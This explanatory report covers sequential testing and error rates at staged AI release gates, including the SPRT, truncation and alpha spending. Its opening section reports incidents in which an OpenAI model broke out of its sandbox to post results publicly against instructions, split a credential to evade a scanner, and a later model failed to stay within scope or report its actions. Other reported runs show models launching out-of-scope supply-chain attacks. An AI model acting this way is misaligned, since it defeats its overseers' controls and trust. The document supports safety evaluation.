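# Sequential testing and error accumulation in staged AI deployment

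## Release decisions, their two errors and what one test can show

Sequential testing is the branch of statistics for data that arrive a little at a time, where the tester can stop as soon as there is enough evidence to decide. Staged deployment is the practice of releasing an AI model first to the developer's own staff, then to a limited group of customers and then to everyone. The developer decides at each stage whether to release the model more widely, and repeats the process for the next version a few months later. Each decision is based on a finite number of tests, so it can be wrong, and the chance of at least one wrong decision grows with the number of decisions.

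A stage is a level of exposure, such as internal use, limited access or general release. A gate is the point between two stages where the developer either releases the model to the next stage or holds it.

### OpenAI's gates, July to November 2026

OpenAI made a series of such decisions in the second half of 2026. By July it had given some of its staff access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model then did things that the existing evaluations had not captured. In one case it was told to post results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the benchmark it was working on came with instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to keep it off the outside network) and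 posted the results on GitHub. In another case a scanner blocked it from using an access credential, so it split the credential in two and rejoined the pieces at runtime.

OpenAI paused internal access. It wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. It then replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then resumed limited access, having in effect made the same release decision twice, with a better test the second time.

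OpenAI moved more slowly with GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and there was early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. It held its largest planned training run for longer, to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Such a hold is a decision to keep collecting data before judging whether the model is dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted on 28 August, that Astra met the Critical threshold, and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

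OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Organisations in the Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the strongest cybersecurity functions. Different abilities of the same model can therefore be at different stages of release.

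OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at respecting limits. OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*).

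A separate incident from the same weeks is easy to confuse with this one. On 20 September a research model in training got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes, that the run stopped about two and a half hours later, and that the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and restarted it on 1 October without internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The hold on the Astra line therefore lasted a little under two months and ended with the release of a different version from the one that had failed.

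OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to levels of capability, governs these decisions. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The Critical rating brings stricter requirements during development as well as before release, so a new finding about capability can reopen a question settled at an earlier gate. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

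Test results can also change after release. OpenAI (2026) revised the GPT-6 Astra system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, on 22 September, nearly three weeks after launch. According to the card's change log, the revision corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark, because the earlier runs had a faulty configuration, and added results on updated versions of some alignment evaluations.

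### Misses and false alarms

A decision at a gate can go wrong in two ways. A miss occurs when a dangerous model is released, and m is the probability of this given that the model is dangerous. A false alarm occurs when an acceptable model is held, and f is the probability of this given that the model is acceptable. If m is 1%, about one in a hundred dangerous models would get through. The share of released models that are dangerous may differ from m, because it also depends on how many dangerous models arrive at the gate.

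Developers learn about some of their misses but hardly any of their false alarms. The first spell of internal use of OpenAI's long-horizon model counts as a miss, though its consequences were fairly limited because few people had access and someone was watching. The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra may have been right or may have been a false alarm, and since the public never used the model, nobody will see how it would have behaved. That seems a good reason to calculate f beforehand.

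This report uses f and m for the two error probabilities because alpha, the letter familiar from clinical trials, could refer to either one. A drug trial starts from the presumption that the drug does not work, and alpha is the probability that a useless drug will pass the trial. The corresponding error at an AI gate is releasing a dangerous model, so clinical alpha corresponds to m. A tester who starts by presuming that the model is safe would instead use alpha for the probability of a false alarm, f.

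Both probabilities come from trials. A trial is one test run of the model, scored as a failure if the dangerous behaviour occurs and as clean otherwise. The length of a run can change its score. OpenAI's long-horizon model took an hour to find the hole in its sandbox, so a test that stopped after twenty minutes would have scored that run as clean.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model fails each trial independently with probability p. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. If this is 0.05 or less, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can rule out a failure rate of p or higher at 95% confidence. For p = 1%, this takes 299 trials, the smallest n for which 0.99^n ≤ 0.05.

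| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 29.2% | 9 |
| 6.3% | 47 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For small failure rates p, the number of trials needed is about 3/p. Conversely, n trials without a failure put an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies this to ordinary software, where certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure.

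The top two rates in the table come from real tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, placed OpenAI's models in simulated cybersecurity exercises. It recorded how often they went outside the permitted scope to carry out a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and AISI noted that the models may have behaved differently because they suspected a simulation.

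Seeing at least one attack with 95% probability takes nine runs at Astra's rate and 47 at Sol's. A tester who ran Sol only ten times would have had about a 52% chance of seeing no attacks (0.937^10 ≈ 0.52). The same report gives a rate of zero for a still older model, GPT-5.5, in a smaller set of tests. If that set had fewer than 47 runs, it cannot rule out with 95% confidence that GPT-5.5 is as prone to such attacks as Sol.

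After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set up "honeypot" tests, in which a model with a very hard task could cheat by attacking the surrounding security infrastructure. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, but does not say how many tests there were. The number of tests hardly matters for comparing the models, since four clean runs are enough to rule out a rate of 56% at 95% confidence. It matters a great deal for estimating Astra's own rate, because ten clean runs would leave room for a failure rate of up to 26%, and it would take 299 to bring that bound down to 1%.

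Two organisations tested the same model within weeks of each other, and its failure rate was zero in one set of simulations and 29.2% in the other. The results do not contradict each other, because the scenarios differed. A failure rate describes a model in a particular set-up, so the arithmetic above applies to deployment only to the extent that the set-up resembles it.

### How far a benchmark can go

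Ruling out a single rate is a fairly crude use of the data. At a gate the developer wants to tell dangerous models from acceptable ones, and the natural measure for this is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if the model is dangerous divided by their probability if it is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the data don't help to distinguish the two. A ratio of 1/10 means the results are ten times more probable from an acceptable model, so the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a tenth of what they were before the test.

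Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, used this measure to ask which failure rates a benchmark of realistic size can certify at all. Let a dangerous model fail at rate p and an acceptable one at a fraction r of that rate. After n clean trials the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n, which for small p is close to e^(−np(1 − r)).

The exponent contains the product of n and p, so a rarer failure needs a proportionately larger test. AdvBench, a widely cited benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the dangerous failure rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is half that, a result with no failures on a test of this size has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which is very little evidence. If the dangerous rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is still half of it, the same result reduces the odds of danger by a factor of more than ten.

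Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can shift belief on a given budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent trials and an acceptable failure rate of half the dangerous one, a clean benchmark result can halve the odds of danger only if the dangerous rate is at least about 1.4 in 100,000. Halving the odds is a lenient standard. For a clean result to cut them a hundredfold, the same formula requires a dangerous rate of at least about 9 in 100,000. Kaur derives the hundredfold standard for a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay.

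| Dangerous failure rate | Clean trials to halve the odds | Clean trials to cut the odds 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Suites of this size are large enough to detect failures that occur about once in a hundred trials but far too small to detect failures that occur once in ten thousand. Kaur argues that if a catastrophic behaviour is that rare, a larger benchmark is the wrong remedy and the case for safety has to rest on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular behaviour is that rare, since nobody has measured the base rates well.

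All of this assumes that the trials are approximately independent. Judging by the numbers, most of the trouble in practice probably comes from that assumption.

Benchmark authors tend to write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one prompt from a template well will probably handle the others well too. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, the standard correction divides the sample size by 3.4. This means 299 clean trials provide roughly as much evidence as 88 independent ones, and the tester would need around 1,000 to rule out a failure rate of 1%. The problem is worse if the model detects the test and behaves well throughout, because all the results then depend on that detection and more trials reveal almost nothing about how the model behaves elsewhere.

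In the same formula, the evidence from a clean trial depends on the gap between how often a dangerous model fails and how often an acceptable one does, and a skilled tester can widen that gap. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign (a sustained attempt by experts to provoke the behaviour) that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine, about as much as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would if a dangerous model failed on 0.1% of them. The percentages are invented, and a real tester would have to measure the success rate against dangerous models on a model known to have the dangerous ability. The campaign also counts as a single trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt builds on the replies to earlier ones.

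A test must also resemble real use, and a larger sample does not improve the resemblance. Kaur compared the prompts of two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, though, so an adversarial benchmark may still resemble what attackers send.

### A running example

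The coming sections use one example to make the methods easier to compare. In this example, a failure rate of 1% is acceptable and a rate of 5% is dangerous. The developer tolerates a false alarm probability f of 10% but a miss probability m of only 1%, because it considers releasing a dangerous model the much worse mistake. The test has a single look, meaning the developer inspects the results once, after all the trials are complete.

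The simplest rule is to hold the model at the first failure. Ninety trials are then enough to keep m below 1%, because 0.95^90 is just under 0.01. But an acceptable model, which fails once in a hundred trials, will usually not survive ninety of them without a failure: f is about 60%. To bring f down, the developer has to tolerate a few failures, and to keep m where it is, the test has to grow. The exact binomial distribution gives these figures:

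| Hold the model at | Fewest trials with m ≤ 1% | Resulting f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more failures | 90 | 60% |
| 2 or more | 130 | 37% |
| 3 or more | 165 | 23% |
| 4 or more | 198 | 14% |
| 5 or more | 229 | 8% |

Only the last rule meets both requirements. Rounded to 230 trials, it has an m of 0.94% and an f of 8.3%.

Five failures in 230 trials is a rate of 2.2%, and the likelihood ratio at that point is about 0.29. This result triggers a hold even though it is more than three times as probable from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one. The rule holds models on evidence that mildly favours them because the developer asked for a miss probability one tenth of the false alarm probability. A hold under this rule means that the test has not shown the model to be safe enough, and does not establish that it is dangerous.

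Checking the results only once, at the end, wastes trials. A model that fails 5% of the time reaches its fifth failure after 100 trials on average, after which the remaining trials cannot change the decision. Abraham Wald's sequential test reduces this waste by checking the likelihood ratio after every trial and stopping when it reaches an upper or lower boundary.

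## Testing one model until the evidence suffices

Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) grew out of a complaint about waste in weapons testing. During the Second World War, the US Navy compared projectile designs by firing them in pairs, and the standard advice was to fix the number of firings beforehand, for example at 1,000. According to Milton Friedman's memoir, quoted in QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, Navy captain Garret Schuyler complained about this to W. Allen Wallis, who ran the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Schuyler said that an experienced ordnance officer would often see after a few hundred or a few thousand rounds that the new design was obviously worse, or obviously better than anyone had hoped.

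Wallis and Friedman suspected that a test that allowed early stopping could outperform the best fixed-size test, even if it was less efficient when it ran to the end. Wallis doubted that they had the mathematics to prove it, so they took the idea to Abraham Wald. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) reproduces Wallis's recollection. Wald was noncommittal at the first meeting. The next day he phoned to say that such tests might exist but would probably be less powerful than the usual ones. A day later he phoned again to say that they did exist and were more powerful, and that he could explain how to make them.

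According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, inspectors were already using a cruder form of sequential testing, drawing a second sample only if the first was inconclusive, when Walter Bartky extended it to many stages in 1943. Wald (1945) published the general theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

### The rule and why it works

The tester keeps a running total, which starts at zero. After each trial the tester adds the logarithm of that trial's likelihood ratio, so the total is always the log likelihood ratio of all the results so far. There are three possible actions:

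- If the total is at or above ln((1 − m)/f), hold the model.
- If the total is at or below ln(m/(1 − f)), release it.
- Otherwise, run another trial.

The boundaries depend only on the two error probabilities. The failure rates determine how far each result moves the total.

To see where the boundaries come from, call the upper one B and the lower one A, both written as likelihood ratios rather than logarithms. Take all the sequences of results that end in a hold. Each of them is at least B times as probable from a dangerous model as from an acceptable one, because that is the condition for stopping there. Adding up their probabilities preserves the inequality, so a hold is at least B times as probable for a dangerous model. A dangerous model ends in a hold with probability 1 − m and an acceptable one with probability f, which gives

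1 − m ≥ B × f.

The same argument for the sequences that end in a release gives

m ≤ A × (1 − f).

If the total always landed exactly on a boundary, both would be equalities, with B = (1 − m)/f and A = m/(1 − f). The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) give this proof and show that the test eventually stops with probability 1, which the proof depends on.

### The running example, trial by trial

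In the running example, the acceptable failure rate is 1%, the dangerous rate is 5%, f is 10% and m is 1%. A failure is five times as likely from the dangerous model, so it adds ln 5 = 1.609 to the total. A clean trial is slightly more likely from the acceptable model, so it changes the total by ln(0.95/0.99) = −0.041. The upper boundary is ln(0.99/0.10) = 2.29 and the lower is ln(0.01/0.90) = −4.50.

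A model with no failures reaches the lower boundary after 110 trials. Each failure raises the number of clean trials needed by about 39 (1.609/0.041). A single failure is never enough to hold the model, because it adds 1.609 and a hold requires 2.29, but two failures within the first 24 trials are enough.

| Failures so far | Hold if the latest failure came by trial | Release if no more failures by trial |
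|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 110 |
| 1 | – | 150 |
| 2 | 24 | 190 |
| 3 | 64 | 230 |
| 4 | 104 | 270 |
| 5 | 144 | 310 |

A tester can write this table before the first trial and then only has to count trials and failures. About a third of models with a 5% failure rate will fail twice in the first 24 trials, compared with 2.4% of models with a 1% rate. A third of the acceptable models have no failures and are released at trial 110.

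Models that fail often need little testing. A model that failed as often as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulations (29.2% of runs) would reach its second failure, which triggers a hold, after about seven trials on average.

The number of trials needed grows quickly as the dangerous behaviour becomes rarer. With failure rates of 0.1% and 0.5% instead of 1% and 5%, a model needs 1,122 clean trials in a row to be released. Sequential testing therefore does not remove the limit on what benchmarks of ordinary size can show about rare failures.

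### How close the errors are to their targets

The total usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. In the example, it overshoots the lower boundary only slightly, because it falls in steps of 0.041. It rises in steps of 1.609, so it overshoots the upper boundary by more, about 0.6 on average when the model is dangerous. Every hold therefore rests on somewhat stronger evidence than the developer asked for. Adding up the probabilities of all possible sequences gives actual error rates of 6.0% for f, against a target of 10%, and 1.01% for m, against a target of 1%.

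Wald argued that his approximate boundaries could not raise either error rate appreciably and that their only practical disadvantage was requiring some extra observations. QuantEcon simulated 20,000 tests in which each observation provided a lot of evidence. With targets of 5% and 10%, the actual error rates were 1.2% and 2.2%.

This is reassuring, but it does not guarantee m. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that the boundaries guarantee only that the sum of the two errors does not exceed the sum of their targets. One error can therefore exceed its target if the other is far enough below its own. The error with target m can be at most m/(1 − f), or 1.11% in the example.

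A developer who has promised that m will not exceed 1% can guarantee it by using the simpler boundaries 1/f and m, which are slightly further apart. In the example, they raise the release point from 110 clean trials to 112, leave the hold points unchanged, and lower m to about 0.93%. I can't see a good reason to use the approximate boundaries at an AI gate when the safer ones require only two more trials.

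Fischer and Ramdas also propose recovering the evidence lost in the jumps by cutting off any step that would overshoot the boundary and using the slack to enlarge the steps before it. Both error rates stay within their targets, and in their simulations the test needed fewer observations than Wald's approximate test. They still recommend the ordinary test where its exact boundaries are known.

A computer can quickly calculate the exact errors for pass/fail trials, so there is little need for approximations based on the bell curve. Bowyer et al. (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that such approximations usually make error bars far too small when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points. Most of the tests in this example are that small.

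### How many trials it takes

The length of the test is random, but Wald found a short way to calculate its average. Let N be the number of trials, S the total when the test stops, and Z the amount that one trial adds. Wald's identity is

E[S] = E[N] × E[Z],

where E stands for the average. The identity would be obvious if N were fixed in advance. It holds here because whether a given trial takes place depends only on the results before it. Each trial that does take place therefore still adds E[Z] on average.

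For an acceptable model, the average step is 0.01 × 1.609 − 0.99 × 0.041 = −0.0247. If we ignore the overshoot, the total ends at 2.29 with probability 0.10 and at −4.50 with probability 0.90, so it ends at −3.82 on average. Dividing −3.82 by −0.0247 shows that the test takes about 154 trials on average.

For a dangerous model, the average step is 0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.041 = +0.0413, and the average end point is 0.99 × 2.29 − 0.01 × 4.50 = 2.22. Dividing the end point by the step gives an average of about 54 trials.

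Both figures are slightly low because they leave out the extra trials used when the total overshoots a boundary. The exact averages are 166 trials for acceptable models and 68 for dangerous ones. The single-look test from the previous section takes 230 in either case, so the sequential test needs 28% fewer trials on acceptable models and 71% fewer on dangerous ones.

Part of the second saving comes from stopping once the result is settled. Compared with a single-look test that stops at the fifth failure, the SPRT saves only about a third.

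These averages depend heavily on the two failure rates chosen. If the developer treated a 2% failure rate as acceptable and kept 5% as the dangerous rate, Wald's approximation would give about 315 trials on average for an acceptable model and 137 for a dangerous one. Both are at least double the original figures, because rates of 2% and 5% are harder to tell apart.

### What the optimality theorem covers

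Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test whose f and m are both no larger than an SPRT's needs at least as many trials on average, whether the model is acceptable or dangerous. A tester therefore cannot finish faster on average on dangerous models by accepting longer tests on acceptable ones, without raising f or m.

The theorem guarantees that an SPRT is optimal only for the error probabilities it actually has. With approximate boundaries, those are an f of 6.0% and an m of 1.01%, so a faster test may exist for the 10% and 1% that the developer wanted.

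It also concerns only two failure rates. The error guarantees extend beyond them in the helpful directions: a model that fails more than 5% of the time is even less likely to get through than one at 5%, and a model that fails less than 1% of the time is even less likely to end in a hold. The two rates can therefore stand for "5% or more" and "1% or less". (Statisticians call such ranges composite hypotheses.)

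The test's error limits don't apply to true failure rates between the two the developer chose. A model with a true failure rate of 2%, for example, is released 62% of the time and held 38% of the time. By choosing these two rates, the developer implicitly accepts either outcome for such a model. If either outcome is unacceptable, the developer has to move the rates closer together and run more trials.

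Models in the middle also take the longest to test, because their failures and clean trials roughly cancel out. The average test length peaks at about 208 trials, when the true rate is close to 2%.

An average of 208 is below 230, but individual tests can run much longer. At a true rate of 2%, 30% of tests are still undecided after 230 trials, and at a rate of 1%, 12% are. The lecture notes prove that the probability of running past n trials shrinks at least geometrically as n grows, so extremely long tests are rare. That may be of little help to a team with a fixed testing budget and a launch date.

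### Putting a limit on the length

The simplest remedy is truncation, which means setting a maximum number of trials and a decision for tests that reach it undecided. At a gate, the natural decision is to hold. Truncating this way turns some releases into holds, which can only lower m but raises f.

If the developer limits the test to 230 trials and holds every undecided model, f rises to 18%, above the permitted 10%. With a limit of 310 trials, f is 9.9%.

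| Test | f | m | Average trials, acceptable model | Average trials, dangerous model | Most trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single look | 8.3% | 0.94% | 230 | 230 | 230 |
| SPRT | 6.0% | 1.01% | 166 | 68 | no limit |
| SPRT, hold if undecided after 310 | 9.9% | 0.97% | 162 | 67 | 310 |

The truncated test meets both original requirements. The developer has to be prepared to run 310 trials, 80 more than with a single look, though only about 4% of acceptable models will still be undecided at that point.

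A more ambitious remedy is to design the test from the start around the failure rate that makes it run longest. In 1957 Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked which test needs the fewest trials on average when the failure rate is the one that makes that test's average longest. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021) solve this numerically for pass/fail trials in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*.

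Their method starts with a guess at the failure rate that takes longest to test. For that rate, the computer works backwards from the last permitted trial, where it chooses the decision with the smaller expected loss from error. At each earlier trial, it compares the expected loss from stopping immediately with that from running one more trial and then deciding. The result is the test with the fewest trials on average at the guessed rate. The researchers then adjust the guess until the test's average length is greatest at that rate. They found such a rate in every case they calculated, although they doubt anyone will prove that one always exists.

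Gary Lorden showed in 1980 that a test built this way has a fixed maximum length if the guessed rate lies between the two hypotheses and the data come from one of the standard families, which include pass/fail trials. Unlike Wald's boundaries, which stay the same distance apart, these move towards each other, so the test requires less and less confidence as trials accumulate, as *Fading Boundaries* (2020) describes.

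By the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem, a Kiefer-Weiss test cannot need fewer samples on average than an SPRT with the same error probabilities when the model's true rate is one of the two the SPRT was built for. The Kiefer-Weiss test is worth considering if a developer expects many models to fall between those rates. For most gates a truncated SPRT seems good enough to me, and it is much easier to explain to an outside auditor. The Kiefer-Weiss problem is still open in more general settings, and *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (2026) studies it without assuming a particular family of distributions.

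### When trials depend on one another

Everything so far assumes independent trials, and a sequential test can go badly wrong without them. Suppose a benchmark has 25 prompts per template, and a model fails every prompt from 5% of the templates and none from the rest. Its overall failure rate of 5% makes it dangerous by the developer's definition. If the tester goes through the benchmark one template at a time, 110 clean trials cover only five templates. The model passes all five with probability 0.95^5, or 77%, although the test was supposed to let through only 1% of dangerous models.

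Choosing a new template at random for every trial solves this problem, as long as there are plenty of templates. The tester could also count each template as one trial, which is safer but much slower.

The trials need not be completely independent. Fischer and Ramdas give a version of the argument in which each result may depend on earlier ones. The bound on m holds if a dangerous model always has at least a 5% chance of failing the next trial, whatever has happened before. A red-teamer may therefore use previous results to choose the next attack, provided the choice never pushes that chance below 5%. Testing template by template breaks this condition, because once the model in this example passes one prompt from a template, it has no chance of failing the next prompt from it. A model that recognises the test and behaves well until it ends also breaks the condition.

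The tested tasks may also not represent the untested ones. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study when results on some tasks can support a guarantee about a family of tasks. When a claim must hold across several environments, the number of tests required depends on how much the environments differ. An SPRT on one environment gives no information about that difference, however long it runs.

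### Concluding that a capability is absent

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the SPRT directly to AI evaluations in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent*, whose abstract is on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference. They argue that evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something dangerous, but rarely rigorous evidence that it can't do so at a rate that matters.

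The null hypothesis in their test is that the model shows the dangerous capability at or above some threshold rate, and it is rejected only if the data are strong enough. The test therefore most directly controls the risk of a miss, which is wrongly declaring the capability absent.

When the threshold is 5% and m is 1%, the fixed-size version of this test is the single-look test from the previous section. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive power curves, which give, for each possible true rate, the probability of declaring the capability absent. At a true rate of 1%, this probability is 1 − f.

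If the model lacks the capability, their sequential version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average for the same error probabilities. That seems plausible, since the saving in the running example is 28% at a true failure rate of 1%. The figure depends heavily on what counts as lacking the capability and which fixed test is the comparison. In the running example, a model that never fails takes 110 trials, less than half of the 230 in the single-look test. But a tester who was sure of seeing no failures could use a fixed test that allows none, which has the same 1% miss probability with 90 trials. The sequential test's 20 additional trials make it possible to release an acceptable model that happens to fail once or twice.

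Bukkapatnam and Karuturi then examine published evaluations and find that several widely cited ones, which reported that a model lacked a dangerous capability, are underpowered for the thresholds their policy claims imply. Twenty trials without a failure, for example, are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence, so they cannot support a claim that the behaviour occurs less than 1% of the time.

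They also cover evaluations that test several capabilities at once. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error probability by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, each test in the running example would have an m of 0.1% instead of 1%, and release would take 165 clean trials instead of 110. This tenfold stricter standard requires only 50% more trials because the boundary depends on the logarithm of m.

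All these tests require the tester to be able to stop after any trial. But evaluators run trials in large batches, often overnight, and experts may need days to judge whether a long run counts as a failure. Evaluators who work this way can check the results only a few times, so they need stopping boundaries designed for those checks.

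## Planning interim looks in advance

Clinical trials faced this constraint long before AI evaluations did. Patients enrol over several years, their outcomes take months to arrive, and the organisers typically meet every four to six months to review the results. Statisticians responded with group-sequential designs, which allow a test to stop early at any of a few planned looks.

### Why repeated looks raise the error

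Suppose two treatments are equally good and researchers test for a difference at the 5% level, so that a single test has a 5% chance of finding a difference that does not exist. If they repeat the test as data accumulate and stop at the first significant result, every look gives them another chance to be wrong. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) studied how fast this error grows in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the figures for evenly spaced looks:

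| Looks, each at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

Five looks at the same experiment produce at least one false finding 14% of the time, compared with 23% for five separate experiments, because each look includes all the earlier data. With more looks, the chance of a false finding still approaches 100%, since the result, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed threshold. The SPRT avoids this problem, even with a look after every trial, because its stopping rule uses the likelihood ratio rather than a significance level.

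At an AI gate, the error that grows in this way is m. In the running example (1% acceptable, 5% dangerous, f of 10%, m of 1%), suppose the developer looks at the results after 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 trials, and releases the model as soon as they would pass a single-look test with an m of 1%. Even zero failures would not be enough to pass at 60 trials, and the later looks allow at most zero, two, four and six failures respectively. Each look on its own would let through at most 0.66% of dangerous models, but together they let through 1.36%.

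### Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries

Pocock's remedy applies the same stricter level at every look. To keep the overall error at 5%, the level has to be 1.58% at each of five looks or 1.06% at each of ten.

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary in 1979 that is extremely strict at the first look and close to the usual single-test threshold at the last. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, compare the two boundaries for five looks. The boundaries below are in standard errors, with the equivalent significance level in brackets. A single test at the 5% level would require 1.96.

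| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 (1.6%) | 4.56 (0.0005%) |
| 2 | 2.41 (1.6%) | 3.23 (0.13%) |
| 3 | 2.41 (1.6%) | 2.63 (0.8%) |
| 4 | 2.41 (1.6%) | 2.28 (2.3%) |
| 5 | 2.41 (1.6%) | 2.04 (4.1%) |

The O'Brien-Fleming value at look k is a constant, 2.04, multiplied by √(5/k). To find the constant, a computer starts with a guess and calculates the probability of crossing the boundary for the first time at each of the five looks when there is no real difference. It raises the constant if these probabilities add up to more than 5% and lowers it if they add up to less. Pocock's constant comes from the same procedure.

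The choice of boundary can decide whether a difference counts as significant. Pocock illustrates his method with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analysed five times. At the last analysis, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other, a difference of 2.06 standard errors. That falls short of Pocock's boundary of 2.41 but just exceeds O'Brien and Fleming's boundary of 2.04. Researchers who picked a boundary after seeing these numbers could have chosen whether to call the difference significant.

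O'Brien-Fleming boundaries add little to the maximum sample size because the last look is almost an ordinary test. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found increases of between 0.4% and 3.8% in designs with one interim look and 500 people per group. A Pocock boundary detects large effects sooner but needs a larger maximum sample for the same chance of detecting a modest effect.

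### Spending the error as data arrive

Both boundaries assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks, but committees do not meet so regularly. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients, planned seven looks with O'Brien-Fleming boundaries. At the sixth look, the result was 2.82 standard errors, above the boundary of 2.23, and the trial stopped almost a year early. Critics pointed out that the meetings had followed the calendar, so the number of deaths between looks had varied. They also asked what the boundary would have been if the committee had called an extra meeting.

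Gordon Lan and David DeMets answered with alpha spending. Instead of fixing the looks, the researchers fix a function that says how much of the permitted error they may have used by the time a given fraction of the data is in. Write t for the fraction of the planned information collected so far, from 0 to 1, and m(t) for the part of an AI gate's miss probability used up by then. The two standard functions are

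O'Brien-Fleming type: m(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

Pocock type: m(t) = m × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability m/2. When m is 1%, z is 2.576.

| Information collected | O'Brien-Fleming type | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | almost 0 | 0.30% |
| 40% | 0.005% | 0.52% |
| 60% | 0.09% | 0.71% |
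| 80% | 0.40% | 0.86% |
| 100% | 1.00% | 1.00% |

At each look, the tester finds how much m is available, subtracts what earlier looks have used, and sets the boundary so that the chance of first crossing it at this look is no more than the remainder. The calculation doesn't depend on the number or dates of future looks, so both can change.

For example, suppose the developer plans 300 trials with the Pocock-type function and a first look after 120. At that look, the function allows a 0.52% chance of releasing a dangerous model. A dangerous model has a 0.21% chance of no failures in 120 trials but a 1.55% chance of one or none, so the developer can release only a model with no failures. If a delay pushes the look to trial 150, the function allows 0.62%. The chance of one failure or none is now 0.41%, so the developer can release a model with one failure.

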